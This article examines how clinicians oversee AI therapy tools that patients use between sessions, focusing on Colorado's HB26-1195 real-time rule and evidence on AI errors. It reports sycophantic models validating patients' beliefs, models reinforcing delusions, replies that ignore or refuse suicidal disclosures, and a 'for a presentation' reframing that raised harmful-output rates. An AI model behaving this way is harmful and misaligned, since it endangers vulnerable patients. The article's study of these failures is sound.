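# Live or later: how clinicians should oversee AI tools that patients use between therapy sessions

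## AI tools between therapy sessions and the ways a clinician can oversee them

Some patients in psychotherapy use artificial intelligence (AI) between appointments to practise a skill, record their moods or talk through a problem. A *between-session AI tool* is software that converses with a patient, or responds to what the patient enters, between appointments with the clinician treating them. The clinician remains responsible for the treatment while the software is running. Legislators, therapists and software companies disagree about how clinicians should supervise these tools, particularly whether they must be present while a patient is using one.

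For example, a patient might see her therapist about panic attacks for 50 minutes every Tuesday. On Wednesday morning, an app prompts her to rate her anxiety from 0 to 10, and she enters a 6. On Thursday, she does a breathing exercise in the same app. At eleven on Friday night, after a quarrel with her sister and while her therapist is asleep, she spends half an hour typing to a language model, a program that generates replies word by word using patterns from a large body of text. Unless the therapist has some way to find out about that conversation, he will learn only what she remembers and chooses to mention on Tuesday.

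### What the tools do

Mood tracking is the simplest of these uses. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, a review of 19 studies, classes mood and behaviour tracking as "monitoring", separate from "intervention support", which covers exercises, education and conversation meant to ease symptoms. A tracker can do little direct harm because it gives the patient little beyond a graph or a reminder. The main danger is that nobody sees an alarming entry.

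In a scripted exercise, people write every line in advance. The software selects the next line based on which answer the patient picks from a fixed menu, or by matching what the patient typed. A therapist could read every line the program can display in an afternoon, but could not check beforehand that the right one will appear at the right moment.

Open conversation with a language model removes even that possibility, because the reply does not exist until the patient has typed her message. Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, warn that a response "can sound therapeutic and still be clinically wrong", for example by validating a belief that the therapist would have challenged or reassuring a patient who needs urgent help. They trace part of the problem to sycophancy, these models' tendency to agree with the user. On Friday night,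 a model that agrees that the sister is impossible may please the patient and help her avoid a conversation she needs to have.

### Tools inside treatment and chatbots outside it

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* compares language models to medicines. When a model serves as therapy, a licensed clinician prescribes it, monitors whether it works and manages adverse events. Without a clinician, it resembles an over-the-counter remedy. Many people already use general chatbots without a clinician. *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 people in Ukraine in which 2.8% had turned to language models for psychological support, compared with 3.9% who had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist. Such use raises serious safety questions, but the dispute over live or later oversight concerns prescribed tools, because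 unprescribed use involves no treating clinician whose hours or presence anyone could regulate.

Which kind a tool is depends on how it is used as well as on its software. Liran (2026), in *AI-Assisted Therapy*, lists the chatbot Wysa among unsupervised wellness products, as distinct from platforms that work alongside psychiatric care. (Liran is a psychiatrist and co-founded Xaia, a company that makes AI therapy tools.) But Wysa also sells a version called Copilot, which keeps a screening history and records incidents for a therapist. A clinician can also make a patient's own use of AI part of the treatment. The psychiatrist Sabet-Sharghi (2026), in *AI-assisted therapy*, has patients first work out with a clinician what problem they are trying to understand, then lets them take it to an AI tool and reviews the result with them at the next visit. He reports no outcomes, so his article is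 evidence only that the practice exists.

Companies that make these tools describe several ways for therapists to supervise them. Ramotar, Scult and colleagues describe a conversational tool named coach in *Responsible AI in mental health*, a white paper from the therapy company Grow Therapy. They report that nearly 80,000 clients used it in its first five months. Therapists can read their clients' exchanges with coach. When the software detects a possible safety concern, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the therapist. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* adds that a therapist can switch coach off for any client. Athletech News describes a similar arrangement at Jimini Health, whose assistant Sage gives patients action plans between sessions under a clinician's supervision. These sources describe how the products are meant to work but don't report how often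 therapists read the exchanges.

### Levels of automation

Several groups have published scales that help to place such tools. Imel, Creed, Kious and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy*, sort systems into four categories:

- **Category A:** people write all the material, and the software selects from it.
- **Category B:** the software evaluates a human therapist's sessions.
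- **Category C:** the software suggests questions or phrasing to a therapist, who delivers the care.
- **Category D:** the software generates its own replies to the patient, with or without supervision.

The breathing exercise on Thursday belongs to category A, and the conversation on Friday belongs to D. In B and C, the patient is still talking to a person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In* recommends choosing among the categories based on clinical risk, the evidence, how complex the judgment is and whether human backup is available. Vivek Srikumar, who co-wrote the framework, is sceptical of D for now. In the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?*, he asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version of a tool when lighter ones, such as note-taking software, can already make clinicians' work easier. The framework's lead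 author, Zac Imel, has a commercial interest in the lighter tools because he co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI quality-improvement programs for behavioural health services.

Category D is too broad for the question of timing. It includes both a model whose every message a therapist watches live and one whose logs a therapist skims once a week. Some people accept the second arrangement, while others accept only the first.

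Schuster and colleagues come closer, because their five levels tie the amount of supervision to what the software can do. A level 1 system answers knowledge questions. A level 2 system can carry one technique through one session, with a therapist structuring its use. A level 3 system stays coherent over weeks but often stops at signs of ambiguity or risk, and it needs "continuous human oversight". A level 4 system handles most of a standard treatment and calls for a human in crises and atypical cases. Level 5, full competence without supervision, is hypothetical. Their example for level 3 is blended therapy, which combines sessions with a therapist and digital work, so "continuous" probably does not mean that a therapist reads every message as it arrives. If they are right, the oversight a tool needs will change as the software improves, which is a problem for any rule that sets one timing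 for all tools. But Schuster and colleagues explicitly present the levels as a technical description, not a recommendation, and they caution that a technically capable system may still fail to make patients better.

They also reject the comparison with self-driving cars that runs through much of this literature. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade et al., 2024) had used it to set out three stages: AI that assists, AI that collaborates under human oversight, and fully autonomous AI. The person in a self-driving car becomes a passenger, but a patient who becomes passive is no longer doing therapy. An overseer therefore needs to check whether the patient is doing the work of therapy, as well as watch for dangerous output.

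Cross and colleagues propose that software and the therapist share the work between sessions. The software prompts the patient to do the agreed practice, summarises progress, and flags deterioration or missed exercises. The therapist decides whether a missed exercise reflects an ordinary bad week, a task that was too demanding, avoidance, strain in the relationship with the therapist, or rising risk. They base this scheme on clinical experience and theory, and present it as a set of hypotheses to test.

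### When the clinician can act

Oversight is *synchronous* when the clinician takes part in the exchange between patient and AI as it happens, and *asynchronous* when the clinician supervises at another time. The timing affects what the therapist can see of Friday night and what he can change.

A clinician can exercise oversight before the patient uses the tool. Under *prior approval*, he reviews and approves AI content before the patient receives it. With *clinician-directed homework*, he assigns a task for her to do with the tool. In both cases he sees the material but not what she will type. He can rewrite a script, narrow the task, or decide that she should not have the tool, and this last decision may matter most. Liran thinks AI tools suit patients who are stable enough for structured work and urges caution with those who are psychotic, manic or in acute crisis. Requiring prior approval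 of each reply would prevent a live conversation, because a patient who wrote on Friday night would have to wait until her therapist released the answer on Saturday.

In synchronous oversight, the clinician is present during the exchange and sees the patient's messages and the model's replies as they appear. Only this timing lets the clinician correct a reply, ask a question, or end the conversation and call the patient before the exchange has run its course. Whether the clinician can stop a bad reply from reaching the patient depends on the tool's design and the clinician's attention. If both see the reply at the same moment, the clinician can only correct it quickly. Robert Levenson, a contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, notes that humans in the loop tire and lose concentration. Automated guardrails such as Grow Therapy's also run in real time, but they are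 not synchronous oversight because no clinician is in the exchange.

*On-call availability* means that the clinician is outside the conversation but can be reached and can step in within minutes. He sees nothing until he is alerted by the patient or by software that detects danger. He can then read back through the conversation and change everything that follows. *Escalation* is the handover of a conversation that shows possible danger from the software to a human who can act. Liran stresses that the software does not call the emergency services and that the duty still falls on a clinician. The main weakness of this arrangement is that a conversation can go wrong without triggering an alert.

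*Guided internet therapy*, in which a person supports a patient through a structured online treatment course, often by written messages, is a partial precedent. Schuster and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no clinically relevant difference between courses with regular guidance and courses with guidance on demand, although patients' motivation differed. They compare guidance on demand to the remote operators who take over a driverless taxi when it meets an ambiguous situation. But most of these courses deliver fixed content, so the result does not automatically apply to software that writes its own replies.

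In *log review*, after a patient's exchange with the AI has ended, the therapist reads all of it, a sample or a summary. The therapist cannot undo what happened but can still call the patient, raise the matter at the next session, change the task or switch the tool off. A full log is an unusually detailed record for psychotherapy. *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy*, a 2019 paper, points out that therapists rarely record sessions outside training. One reason is the work of listening to the recordings, and reading logs creates a similar burden.

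Oversight depends largely on who reads the log and how soon. Ramotar and colleagues describe a system at Grow Therapy in which the company's clinical team reviews flagged conversations and a random sample, while the treating therapist receives alerts and may read the rest. Wysa says Copilot directs a high-risk user to emergency services, offers calming tools in the app, and records the incident so the therapist can review it at the next session. For the patient in the example, that review would come almost four days later.

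A *check-in* is a scheduled message or call in which the clinician asks how the patient is doing and adjusts the plan. The therapist hears the patient's own account, which may leave out her conversation with the model but may also include things no log contains, such as that she has stopped sleeping. If he checked in on Saturday morning, he could still change the plan for the rest of her week.

Therapists can combine these forms of oversight. Sabet-Sharghi's practice includes both a task set in advance and a review afterwards, and a clinic could also have someone on call.

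### The question and what depends on it

Must a clinician be present for every therapeutic exchange between a patient and an AI tool to protect the patient, or is oversight at other times enough? The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) requires the clinician to be present. It prohibits licensed therapists from letting an AI system engage in "therapeutic communication" with a client unless the therapist, client and system interact in real time.

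Experts can want a human in the loop without agreeing with Colorado. In the American Academy's report, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman says a human must always be in the loop. The law professor Henry Greely would require one until solid evidence shows that care without one is at least as good, and Daniel Barron would decide task by task whether one is needed. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested the therapy chatbot Therabot in a trial with human monitoring, says no generative AI is ready to work alone in mental health care. He adds that "the nature of that loop can vary", which leaves room for a therapist to read the log later.

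The timing of oversight affects three things. The first is how much harm it prevents, including missed suicidal crises, bad advice, and the slower damage of dependence on the tool. Jacobson considers these risks unacceptably high without oversight. Levenson accepts that early caution is sensible but asks researchers to compare the rate of terrible events with the rate among human therapists, who also miss things.

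The second consideration is clinician time. Supervising live takes at least a minute of the therapist's time for every minute the patient spends with the tool, and a therapist who must be there anyway might reasonably ask why he doesn't talk to the patient himself. Reviewing a sample or a summary takes far less time, and setting a task for the patient uses part of a session that was already scheduled.

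If the tool may run only while the therapist is present, a patient will not be able to use it between visits, for example at eleven on Friday night. She may cope well enough without it, or she may open a general chatbot that has no connection to her therapist. In that case, no clinician will see the conversation, even though the rule was meant to include one.

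## A law that requires the clinician to be present in real time: Colorado's HB26-1195

Colorado's law took effect on 12 August 2026. It binds *regulated professionals*, meaning people who may lawfully provide psychotherapy in the state and answer to its licensing boards. They include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, and marriage and family therapists. Subsection (5)(a) of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) sets the real-time condition, which applies to "any form of therapeutic communication" between an AI system and a client. If the patient who quarrelled with her sister is typing to a tool from her therapist at eleven on Friday night, and the conversation counts as therapeutic communication, the therapist must be taking part in it at that moment or the tool must be off.

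### What the rule requires of a therapist

The act defines interactions as synchronous when they happen simultaneously and the client and the professional both participate actively. It adds that reviewing an interaction after it has occurred does not count. This excludes all log review, even if the therapist reads the whole transcript five minutes after the patient closes the app. On-call availability does not qualify either, because a therapist who could join within minutes is not yet participating. If an alert brings the therapist into the conversation, he complies only from that moment on.

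A therapist who silently watches the patient and the model type to each other is a harder case. He is present and could step in, which is much of the purpose of live oversight, but watching may not count as "active participation". The act doesn't specify how much he must contribute or whether he may take part in several conversations at once. It also doesn't require video or a shared room, so a therapist who types into the same chat window would seem to comply.

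*Therapeutic communication* is any verbal, nonverbal or written interaction that takes place in a clinical or professional setting and meets the state's definition of psychotherapy services. The act gives five examples:

- interacting with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts, emotions or experiences
- providing guidance, strategies or interventions meant to achieve mental health outcomes
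- offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress
- working with clients on therapeutic goals or treatment plans
- giving behavioural feedback meant to promote psychological growth or address a mental health condition

General wellness education falls outside the definition. The examples are broad enough to describe much of what any friendly chatbot does, so the law's limits have to come from the definition of psychotherapy and the word "setting".

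The summary printed with the Colorado General Assembly's first version of *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) restates the existing definition of psychotherapy as treatment, assessment or counselling in a professional relationship, for purposes such as relieving mental disorders or resolving emotional conflicts, normally following a planned procedure. The existing law also says that legislators wanted this definition read in its "narrowest sense". A therapist could therefore argue that one reassuring line from a mood tracker is not psychotherapy. The therapist could also argue that a patient's bedroom is not a clinical or professional setting, but this argument is weak because patients also attend video therapy from their bedrooms, and few people would call those sessions unprofessional. If "setting" referred only to the physical place, the rule would exclude nearly every tool that patients use between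 appointments.

A separate rule in subsection (5)(b) has no real-time condition. It prohibits a professional from letting an AI system generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval". In effect, the professional must approve the material before the patient sees it, although the act does not say so explicitly. A therapist could have software draft a week of exercises on Monday night, correct them on Tuesday morning and give them to the patient that afternoon. But if the software then coaches the patient through the exercises in conversation, the coaching falls under (5)(a), which does not accept oversight at another time for therapy that the system delivers.

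The act's rules for support tasks are similar to its rules for treatment plans. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes, tracking progress and collecting mood ratings, as long as they remain responsible for reviewing the output. The act sets no deadline for this review.

Breaking these rules violates the statute that governs the mental health professions, and the licensing boards handle discipline, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act. The ban covers anyone lawfully permitted to provide psychotherapy in Colorado. The disciplinary clause covers a slightly smaller group, people who hold a licence, registration or certificate under that statute. Professionals must also give each client written information about the prohibitions at the first contact.

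### From a ban to a real-time condition

The bill that Colorado legislators introduced on 11 February 2026 would have banned AI systems from directly interacting with clients in therapeutic communication, even if a therapist was present in real time. It would also have banned professionals from letting AI detect "emotions or mental states". This would have undercut asynchronous oversight, since software cannot alert a therapist to a crisis unless it can recognise one.

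On 13 April, a floor amendment from Representative Gretchen Rydin, one of the bill's sponsors, replaced the ban on interaction with the current condition and dropped the ban on detecting emotions (L.009; Colorado General Assembly, *House Floor Amendment*, 2026). It also lengthened the list of exempt tools from four kinds to more than a dozen. The amendment used the phrase "synchronous, real-time interaction" without defining "synchronous". The House passed the bill in that form three days later by 62 votes to none.

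On 6 May, the Senate health committee adopted L.011, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), which added both sentences of the definition, including the one that explicitly excludes later review. The ordinary meaning of "real-time" probably excluded log review already. A week earlier, the committee's chair had received a letter asking that therapists be allowed to direct patients to AI tools without being present. The committee's summary of the hearing doesn't show whether the letter prompted the definition.

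A second committee amendment, L.012, would have made a breach of (5)(a) an unfair or deceptive trade practice as well as a matter for the licensing boards. Two days later, Senator Judy Amabile's floor amendment, L.016, removed that provision by striking four lines from page 2 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Report* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 33 to 2 on 11 May, the House accepted the changes the next day, and the governor signed it on 3 June.

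The law lets a therapist use AI for administrative tasks, to analyse a client's progress, to draft a treatment plan for the therapist's approval, or to talk with a client while the therapist takes part. Descriptions of the law often match an earlier draft. Fish's March report for a television station, *Colorado lawmakers look to limit artificial intelligence use in licensed therapy*, accurately describes the original ban. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1195* (2026), which records the Senate hearing in May, still describes a ban on AI that engages directly in therapeutic communication and omits the exception for live sessions. When the law took effect, Colorado House Democrats announced that it limits AI to administrative tasks under a professional's oversight, which omits the other three uses.

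### The exemptions

Subsection (9) exempts wellness tools from the act, including those for self-help, therapeutic homework, coaching, journaling, "reflections", goal setting, mood monitoring, breathing exercises and safety planning. To be exempt, a tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and it must disclose clearly and conspicuously that it is no substitute for clinical care.

The final text is slightly ambiguous about which exempt technologies the conditions cover. Because the conditions follow the words "or other wellness tools", a company might claim that they limit only those other tools, not homework or journaling. The drafting history suggests otherwise. In L.009 the conditions were separate items that plainly applied to every exempt technology, and the General Assembly's official summary of the act still describes them that way.

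The act does not require therapists to oversee exempt tools. A therapist need not be present while a patient uses one, read a log, answer an alert or check in. So for AI conversations between sessions, the act requires either the therapist's live participation or no supervision at all. Some exempt uses are serious. In safety planning, for example, a patient works out what to do and whom to contact if suicidal thoughts return. A therapist may recommend an AI tool for this and never look at what it produced, provided the tool meets the two conditions.

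Subsection (9)(b) exempts technology that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, approved or cleared for a use that includes delivering behavioural health interventions. It also exempts technology under "enforcement discretion", the FDA's practice of not enforcing certain requirements against some products. In both cases, the same two conditions apply. On a plain reading, a chatbot authorised to treat depression would not be exempt, because its authorised use is treating a mental health disorder, which fails the first condition.

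The manufacturer could argue that the chatbot only supports treatment that the therapist provides. That might work for a product that the FDA had authorised as an addition to care, depending on the exact wording. The manufacturer could also argue that legislators cannot have meant to write an FDA exemption that excludes treatments. But even on the plain reading, the exemption can still cover products that teach a coping skill without claiming to treat a disorder. The condition was also deliberate, since L.009 applied it to FDA-approved technology in April and L.011 repeated it when the Senate committee gave such technology its own paragraph. Citizen Portal's *Colorado panel advances bill to keep AI from replacing licensed psychotherapists* (2026), an AI-generated account of the hearing, reports that the bill does not apply to FDA-approved treatments, but it omits the condition that makes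 this doubtful.

Losing the exemption doesn't by itself make a product illegal for therapists to use, because subsection (5)(a) covers only an "artificial intelligence system", which the act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A treatment program that shows every patient the same lessons in the same order may not infer anything, in which case the rule doesn't apply. It is less clear whether the rule covers a program that selects from prewritten material according to the patient's answers.

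The exemptions give companies an incentive not to market their software as treatment. If a company proves that its chatbot relieves panic disorder and markets it for that purpose, the chatbot falls under the real-time rule. Similar software sold as a reflective journal has a better chance of avoiding the rule, even with less evidence that it helps anyone. How far this works depends on whether "treat" refers to what a company claims or to what its product does, and the act doesn't define the word.

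Subsection (8) separately exempts research. Professionals may help develop, test or evaluate an AI system if an institutional review board, a committee that vets studies on human subjects, oversees the work. The system must not be offered to consumers or provide psychotherapy outside the study. Researchers in Colorado could therefore run a trial comparing live participation with log review, even though therapists there are not allowed to adopt log review for treatment chatbots in ordinary practice.

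### Chatbots with no clinician

Earlier drafts restricted chatbots that people use on their own more heavily. The version the House passed in April had two provisions that reached beyond licensed professionals. One barred anyone from offering psychotherapy to the public, including through AI, unless a regulated professional conducted it. The other barred an AI system from providing psychotherapy, counselling or diagnosis unless the use met the real-time condition. The Senate committee's amendment L.013 deleted both provisions.

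The final act regulates what companies may claim. An AI system's advertising, interface or output must not imply that a licensed professional provides or endorses its output, or that the output is equivalent to such a professional's services. Companies also may not claim that the system provides psychotherapy, or suggest that a user's data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. According to the General Assembly's summary, such claims are unfair or deceptive trade practices under the state's consumer protection law. HB26-1195 does not prohibit a general chatbot that makes no such claims from discussing the quarrel with the patient.

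The rule may still apply to her therapist if he encourages this. Subsection (5) forbids professionals to "allow" AI systems to engage clients in therapeutic communication, and the act does not explain how much involvement "allow" requires. A therapist who merely learns that a client talks to a chatbot has probably not "allowed" it. Sabet-Sharghi's practice of sending patients to an AI tool with an agreed question is more likely to count as allowing it. A Colorado therapist who did the same with a general chatbot would have to rely on the chatbot qualifying as a self-help or reflection tool with a conspicuous enough disclosure, because his review at the next visit would not satisfy the rule.

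### Four cases

Applying the text to particular tools shows where a therapist can be confident and where he would be guessing.

The patient who rates her anxiety at 6 out of 10 on Wednesday is a fairly easy case. Her therapist doesn't have to be present, because L.013 added mood rating scales to the support tasks for which a therapist may use AI, and mood monitoring is also on the list of exempt tools. If he relies on the support provision, he must take responsibility for reviewing the ratings. A tracker that only draws a graph may not be an AI system at all. The case is less clear if the app answers a 9 with several sentences of comfort, because the act lists emotional support in response to distress as an example of therapeutic communication.

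It is less clear whether an AI journal is exempt. Suppose that on Friday night the patient writes about her sister, and the software responds with questions and a short account of what she seems to be feeling. The act exempts journaling and "reflections", but it also lists reflecting a client's emotions as an example of therapeutic communication. Since none of the section applies to an exempt tool, the answer depends on whether the journal treats a disorder. Her therapist's decision to assign it does not settle that by itself, because the act also exempts therapeutic homework, which therapists assign to help with treatment. A journal that keeps to open questions and carries the disclosure is probably exempt. One that interprets her panic attacks and proposes ways to overcome them looks much more like treatment, but the act gives no test for when a journal becomes treatment.

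An AI-led exposure exercise for her diagnosed panic disorder very likely falls under the real-time rule. The patient deliberately brings on the sensations she fears, for instance by breathing fast until she feels dizzy, and finds that they pass. Software that decides when she should continue, encourages her and responds to her fear is delivering an intervention for a disorder. The homework exemption doesn't cover this, because exempt homework must not treat disorders, and the same condition would apply even if the software had FDA authorisation. The therapist would have to take part live. It would be safer for him to write the steps himself, or approve an AI draft of them, and let her follow the page with a timer, but he would lose whatever the software's responses would have added.

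A therapist who joins the patient and a chatbot on video meets the central condition if he does more than watch. However, the chatbot might propose a new exercise during the session, and under (5)(b) the therapist must review and approve therapeutic recommendations. If he and the patient see the proposal at the same time, he can approve or reject it only after she has read it. A cautious therapist would use software that shows him the recommendation first. If the AI system records or transcribes the session, he also needs the patient's written consent, and he must first tell her in writing that he will use AI and for what purpose.

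### Who supported the rule, and who opposed it

Rydin, a licensed clinical social worker and addiction counsellor, sponsored the bill with Representative Javier Mabrey and Senators Amabile and Kyle Mullica. She told Fish that people mistake chatbots' advice for professional advice, and that psychotherapy "has to be between human to human". In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Passes Committee*, Amabile pointed to lawsuits over deaths that plaintiffs blame on chatbots, and argued that chatbots must not replace certified providers.

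These are reasons to worry about software that replaces a therapist. They support the limits on misleading claims better than they support (5)(a), which restricts therapists who are still treating the patient. Rydin's more relevant argument is that some members of her profession introduced AI that mimics therapy and then withdrew it because they found it unsafe and unhelpful. Fish's report gives no examples, so it is hard to know whether or how therapists supervised those tools. After the governor signed the bill, Mabrey said in a release from Colorado House Democrats that chatbots should not be used for therapy "without oversight and transparency", but a therapist who reads every log could agree with that and still object to the law.

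The Colorado Psychological Association, the Colorado Counseling Association and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill at the House committee hearing in March and the Senate committee hearing in May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summaries. The advocacy organisation Mental Health Colorado joined them in May. The summaries don't give the organisations' reasons. Citizen Portal gives reasons for two of them, though it misdates the committee's vote and deserves some caution. It reports that the counsellors' association described psychotherapy as a relationship that needs a licensed person's judgment in real time, and that the psychologists' association wanted protection against misleading marketing and wanted practitioners to stay accountable to licensing boards.

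If therapy depends on noticing a hesitation and changing course, as the counsellors argue, reading about the hesitation later is a poor substitute. The argument is weaker for a breathing exercise or a thought record, which patients have long done at home with no therapist watching. The associations also have an interest in the outcome, because their members sell the service that AI tools might partly replace. Alyssa Wermers, a clinical social worker who supported the bill, was open about this interest, writing to the Senate committee that the bill "protects the professions of trained mental health providers". She also praised it for stopping AI from interpreting emotional states, a ban that the House had removed three weeks earlier.

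Three representatives of SonderMind, a Colorado company with more than 5,800 therapists in the state, asked the House committee for amendments in March. By May, after the bill had changed, the company supported it. Its general counsel, Carmen Feldman, explained why in testimony that the Senate committee published with ATA Action's letter. SonderMind's chatbot, Sonder, runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and lets clients reflect and practise coping skills between sessions. Feldman credited the company's work with legislators and others for an exemption that covers journaling, session preparation, mood monitoring, crisis directories and therapeutic homework. She also welcomed the removal of a ban on detecting emotions that would have stopped Sonder from identifying users in crisis and directing them to a suicide hotline.

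SonderMind's support is therefore weak evidence that the real-time rule is workable. The company helped write the law's exemptions with tools like its own in mind, and if Sonder qualifies for them, SonderMind's therapists would not have to attend its conversations. Whether Sonder qualifies depends on what it does when a client with a diagnosis practises a coping skill for that diagnosis. Feldman did not address that case.

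She also told the committee that providers would not be liable for technological bugs or data breaches that an AI developer or deployer caused. The enacted clause is narrower. It provides that nothing in "this section", which covers misleading claims, imposes liability on professionals for such defects. The clause creates no new liability for therapists, but on its face it does not shield them from claims under other law, such as negligence. According to Citizen Portal, the executive director of the Colorado Behavioral Healthcare Council promised the council's support if the committee adopted the amendments on liability.

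The clearest objection to the real-time condition came from ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association. Its members include hospital systems, technology companies and developers of digital treatments, many of whom would gain if therapists could prescribe AI tools freely. In a letter of 29 April, it praised the bill as better drafted than similar bills in other states and called the exemptions "well-calibrated". It objected to (5)(a) because the rule would stop a therapist from directing an established patient to a "clinically validated" tool between sessions. It argued that this is when the tools are most useful, especially for rural patients. It added that therapists already assign homework and recommend wellness apps, and that clinicians prescribe medication without watching the patient take it.

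The letter somewhat overstates what the rule forbids. One of its examples is a mood-tracking app "with therapeutic components", which might qualify for the exemption that ATA Action praised. Its example of a cognitive behavioural therapy tool is stronger, because the exemptions exclude tools validated as treatments for a disorder. ATA Action also asked legislators to wait until Colorado's general AI law had taken effect, in case the bill conflicted with it.

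ATA Action proposed replacing (5)(a) with a permission. A licensed professional could direct an established patient to use AI for therapeutic communication on these conditions:

1. The professional and the patient have an established relationship.
2. The professional keeps "ultimate decision making authority" over diagnosis and treatment.
3. The patient, or a legal representative, learns in writing beforehand that the professional will use an AI system and for what specific purpose.
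4. The patient or representative consents in writing.
5. The professional does not deny psychotherapy to a patient who refuses or later withdraws consent.

The consent terms closely follow those that the bill already set for recording sessions. ATA Action described its text as allowing AI use with "appropriate consent and oversight", but the text does not require therapists to review logs, hold check-ins or have dangerous conversations passed to a human. A therapist could get signed consent, switch the tool on and never read the conversations, keeping authority over the treatment but possibly never learning of a reason to use it. The proposal also omits the clinical validation that the letter relies on, so it would cover untested chatbots too.

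The comparison with medication makes these omissions harder to defend. A drug has usually been through trials before a doctor can prescribe it, and a careful prescriber follows up to check whether it is working and what harm it is doing. ATA Action's text would let patients take the treatment home, as a prescription does, but would not require the testing or the follow-up.

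## What a clinician who is present can prevent

When an AI tool gives a harmful reply or misses a warning sign, a therapist who is present can protect the patient only by noticing the error and intervening before the patient acts. Researchers have studied the AI's errors, whether people notice them, and whether they intervene in time, though mostly outside therapy. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

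### How often the AI goes wrong

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, compared Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, with six general-purpose models. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. In one test they used prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, and counted the replies that contained potentially harmful content. Ash's overall rate was 6.2%, while the general models' rates ran from 18% to 52%. The rates also varied a good deal by topic:

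| System | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% | 24.5% |

A therapist can't assume that an update makes a model safer, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on every topic. Small changes in wording also mattered. Adding "This is for a presentation" to the eating disorder prompts raised Ash's rate to 18% and Kimi K2's to 90.7%.

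These figures are for models without the instructions and safety filters that a company might add when building a therapy product. They are also counts of harmful text, and nobody knows how often a real patient would have acted on it.

A reply can fail a patient without containing anything dangerous. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested eight models on messages in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the risk came from replies that ignored the disclosure, and refusals to engage added to the risk. The models' internal activity suggests that they may refuse suicidal people through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but did not reliably make their replies safer and may have made some riskier. A therapist therefore shouldn't expect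 to fix the problem just by giving the tool the patient's history.

Ash's low rate of harmful content may have a drawback of this kind. In a separate test of 30 questions about suicide, Ash directly answered about 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, whereas the three GPT-5 models answered all of them. An indirect answer can still be kind, but a therapist would probably answer these questions directly.

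Human raters also find more mediocre replies than unsafe ones. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), raters judged replies from nine models, most of them now old. On safety, 10% of replies from Qwen-2.5 and 8.2% from Qwen-3 fell below the acceptable level. On guidance, empathy and helpfulness, the share below that level ranged from 7% to 77% among the models that anyone can download and run. Many of the replies a therapist could improve by being present are therefore poor rather than unsafe, and these rarely need correcting within a minute.

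Tests of single replies miss problems that build up over a conversation. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models hold whole therapy conversations with simulated patients and used other language models to score them. Every model averaged below 4 out of 6, and habits typical of AI were a particular weakness. The scores measure quality, not how often the models cause harm. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company. Stamatis and colleagues point out that simulated patients tend to be unrealistically agreeable. Real patients may be harder to help, but also quicker to object to a bad reply.

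Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 real users' conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. A language model searched them for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that Ash's safety classifier had missed. The clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of these. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 and failed to in the other three, all of which involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user told Ash about an urge to cut herself, and Ash calmed her without mentioning a hotline. She later wrote that the urge had gone away.

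Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. This is encouraging, but six out of six is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The audit checked only whether the resources appeared, so a reply could pass and still be clumsy or cold.

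None of these tests measured how models respond to delusions. Stamatis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which general-purpose models reinforced delusional beliefs, and Pombal and colleagues list the reinforcement of maladaptive beliefs among the known faults of current systems. A model that agrees with a patient's suspicion about her neighbours may give her new reasons for it in every reply, which is a strong reason for a clinician to be present but also a strong reason not to give her the tool.

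### Whether the therapist notices

A therapist on a video call can notice things that a transcript leaves out. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, Daniel Barron describes how psychiatrists learn to read a patient's tone of voice, shifts in body language and emotional state. If a patient types "I'm fine" while crying, the model and anyone who reads the log later see only the words. A therapist who joins by text, as Colorado's rule seems to allow, learns little more than they would from reading the log afterward.

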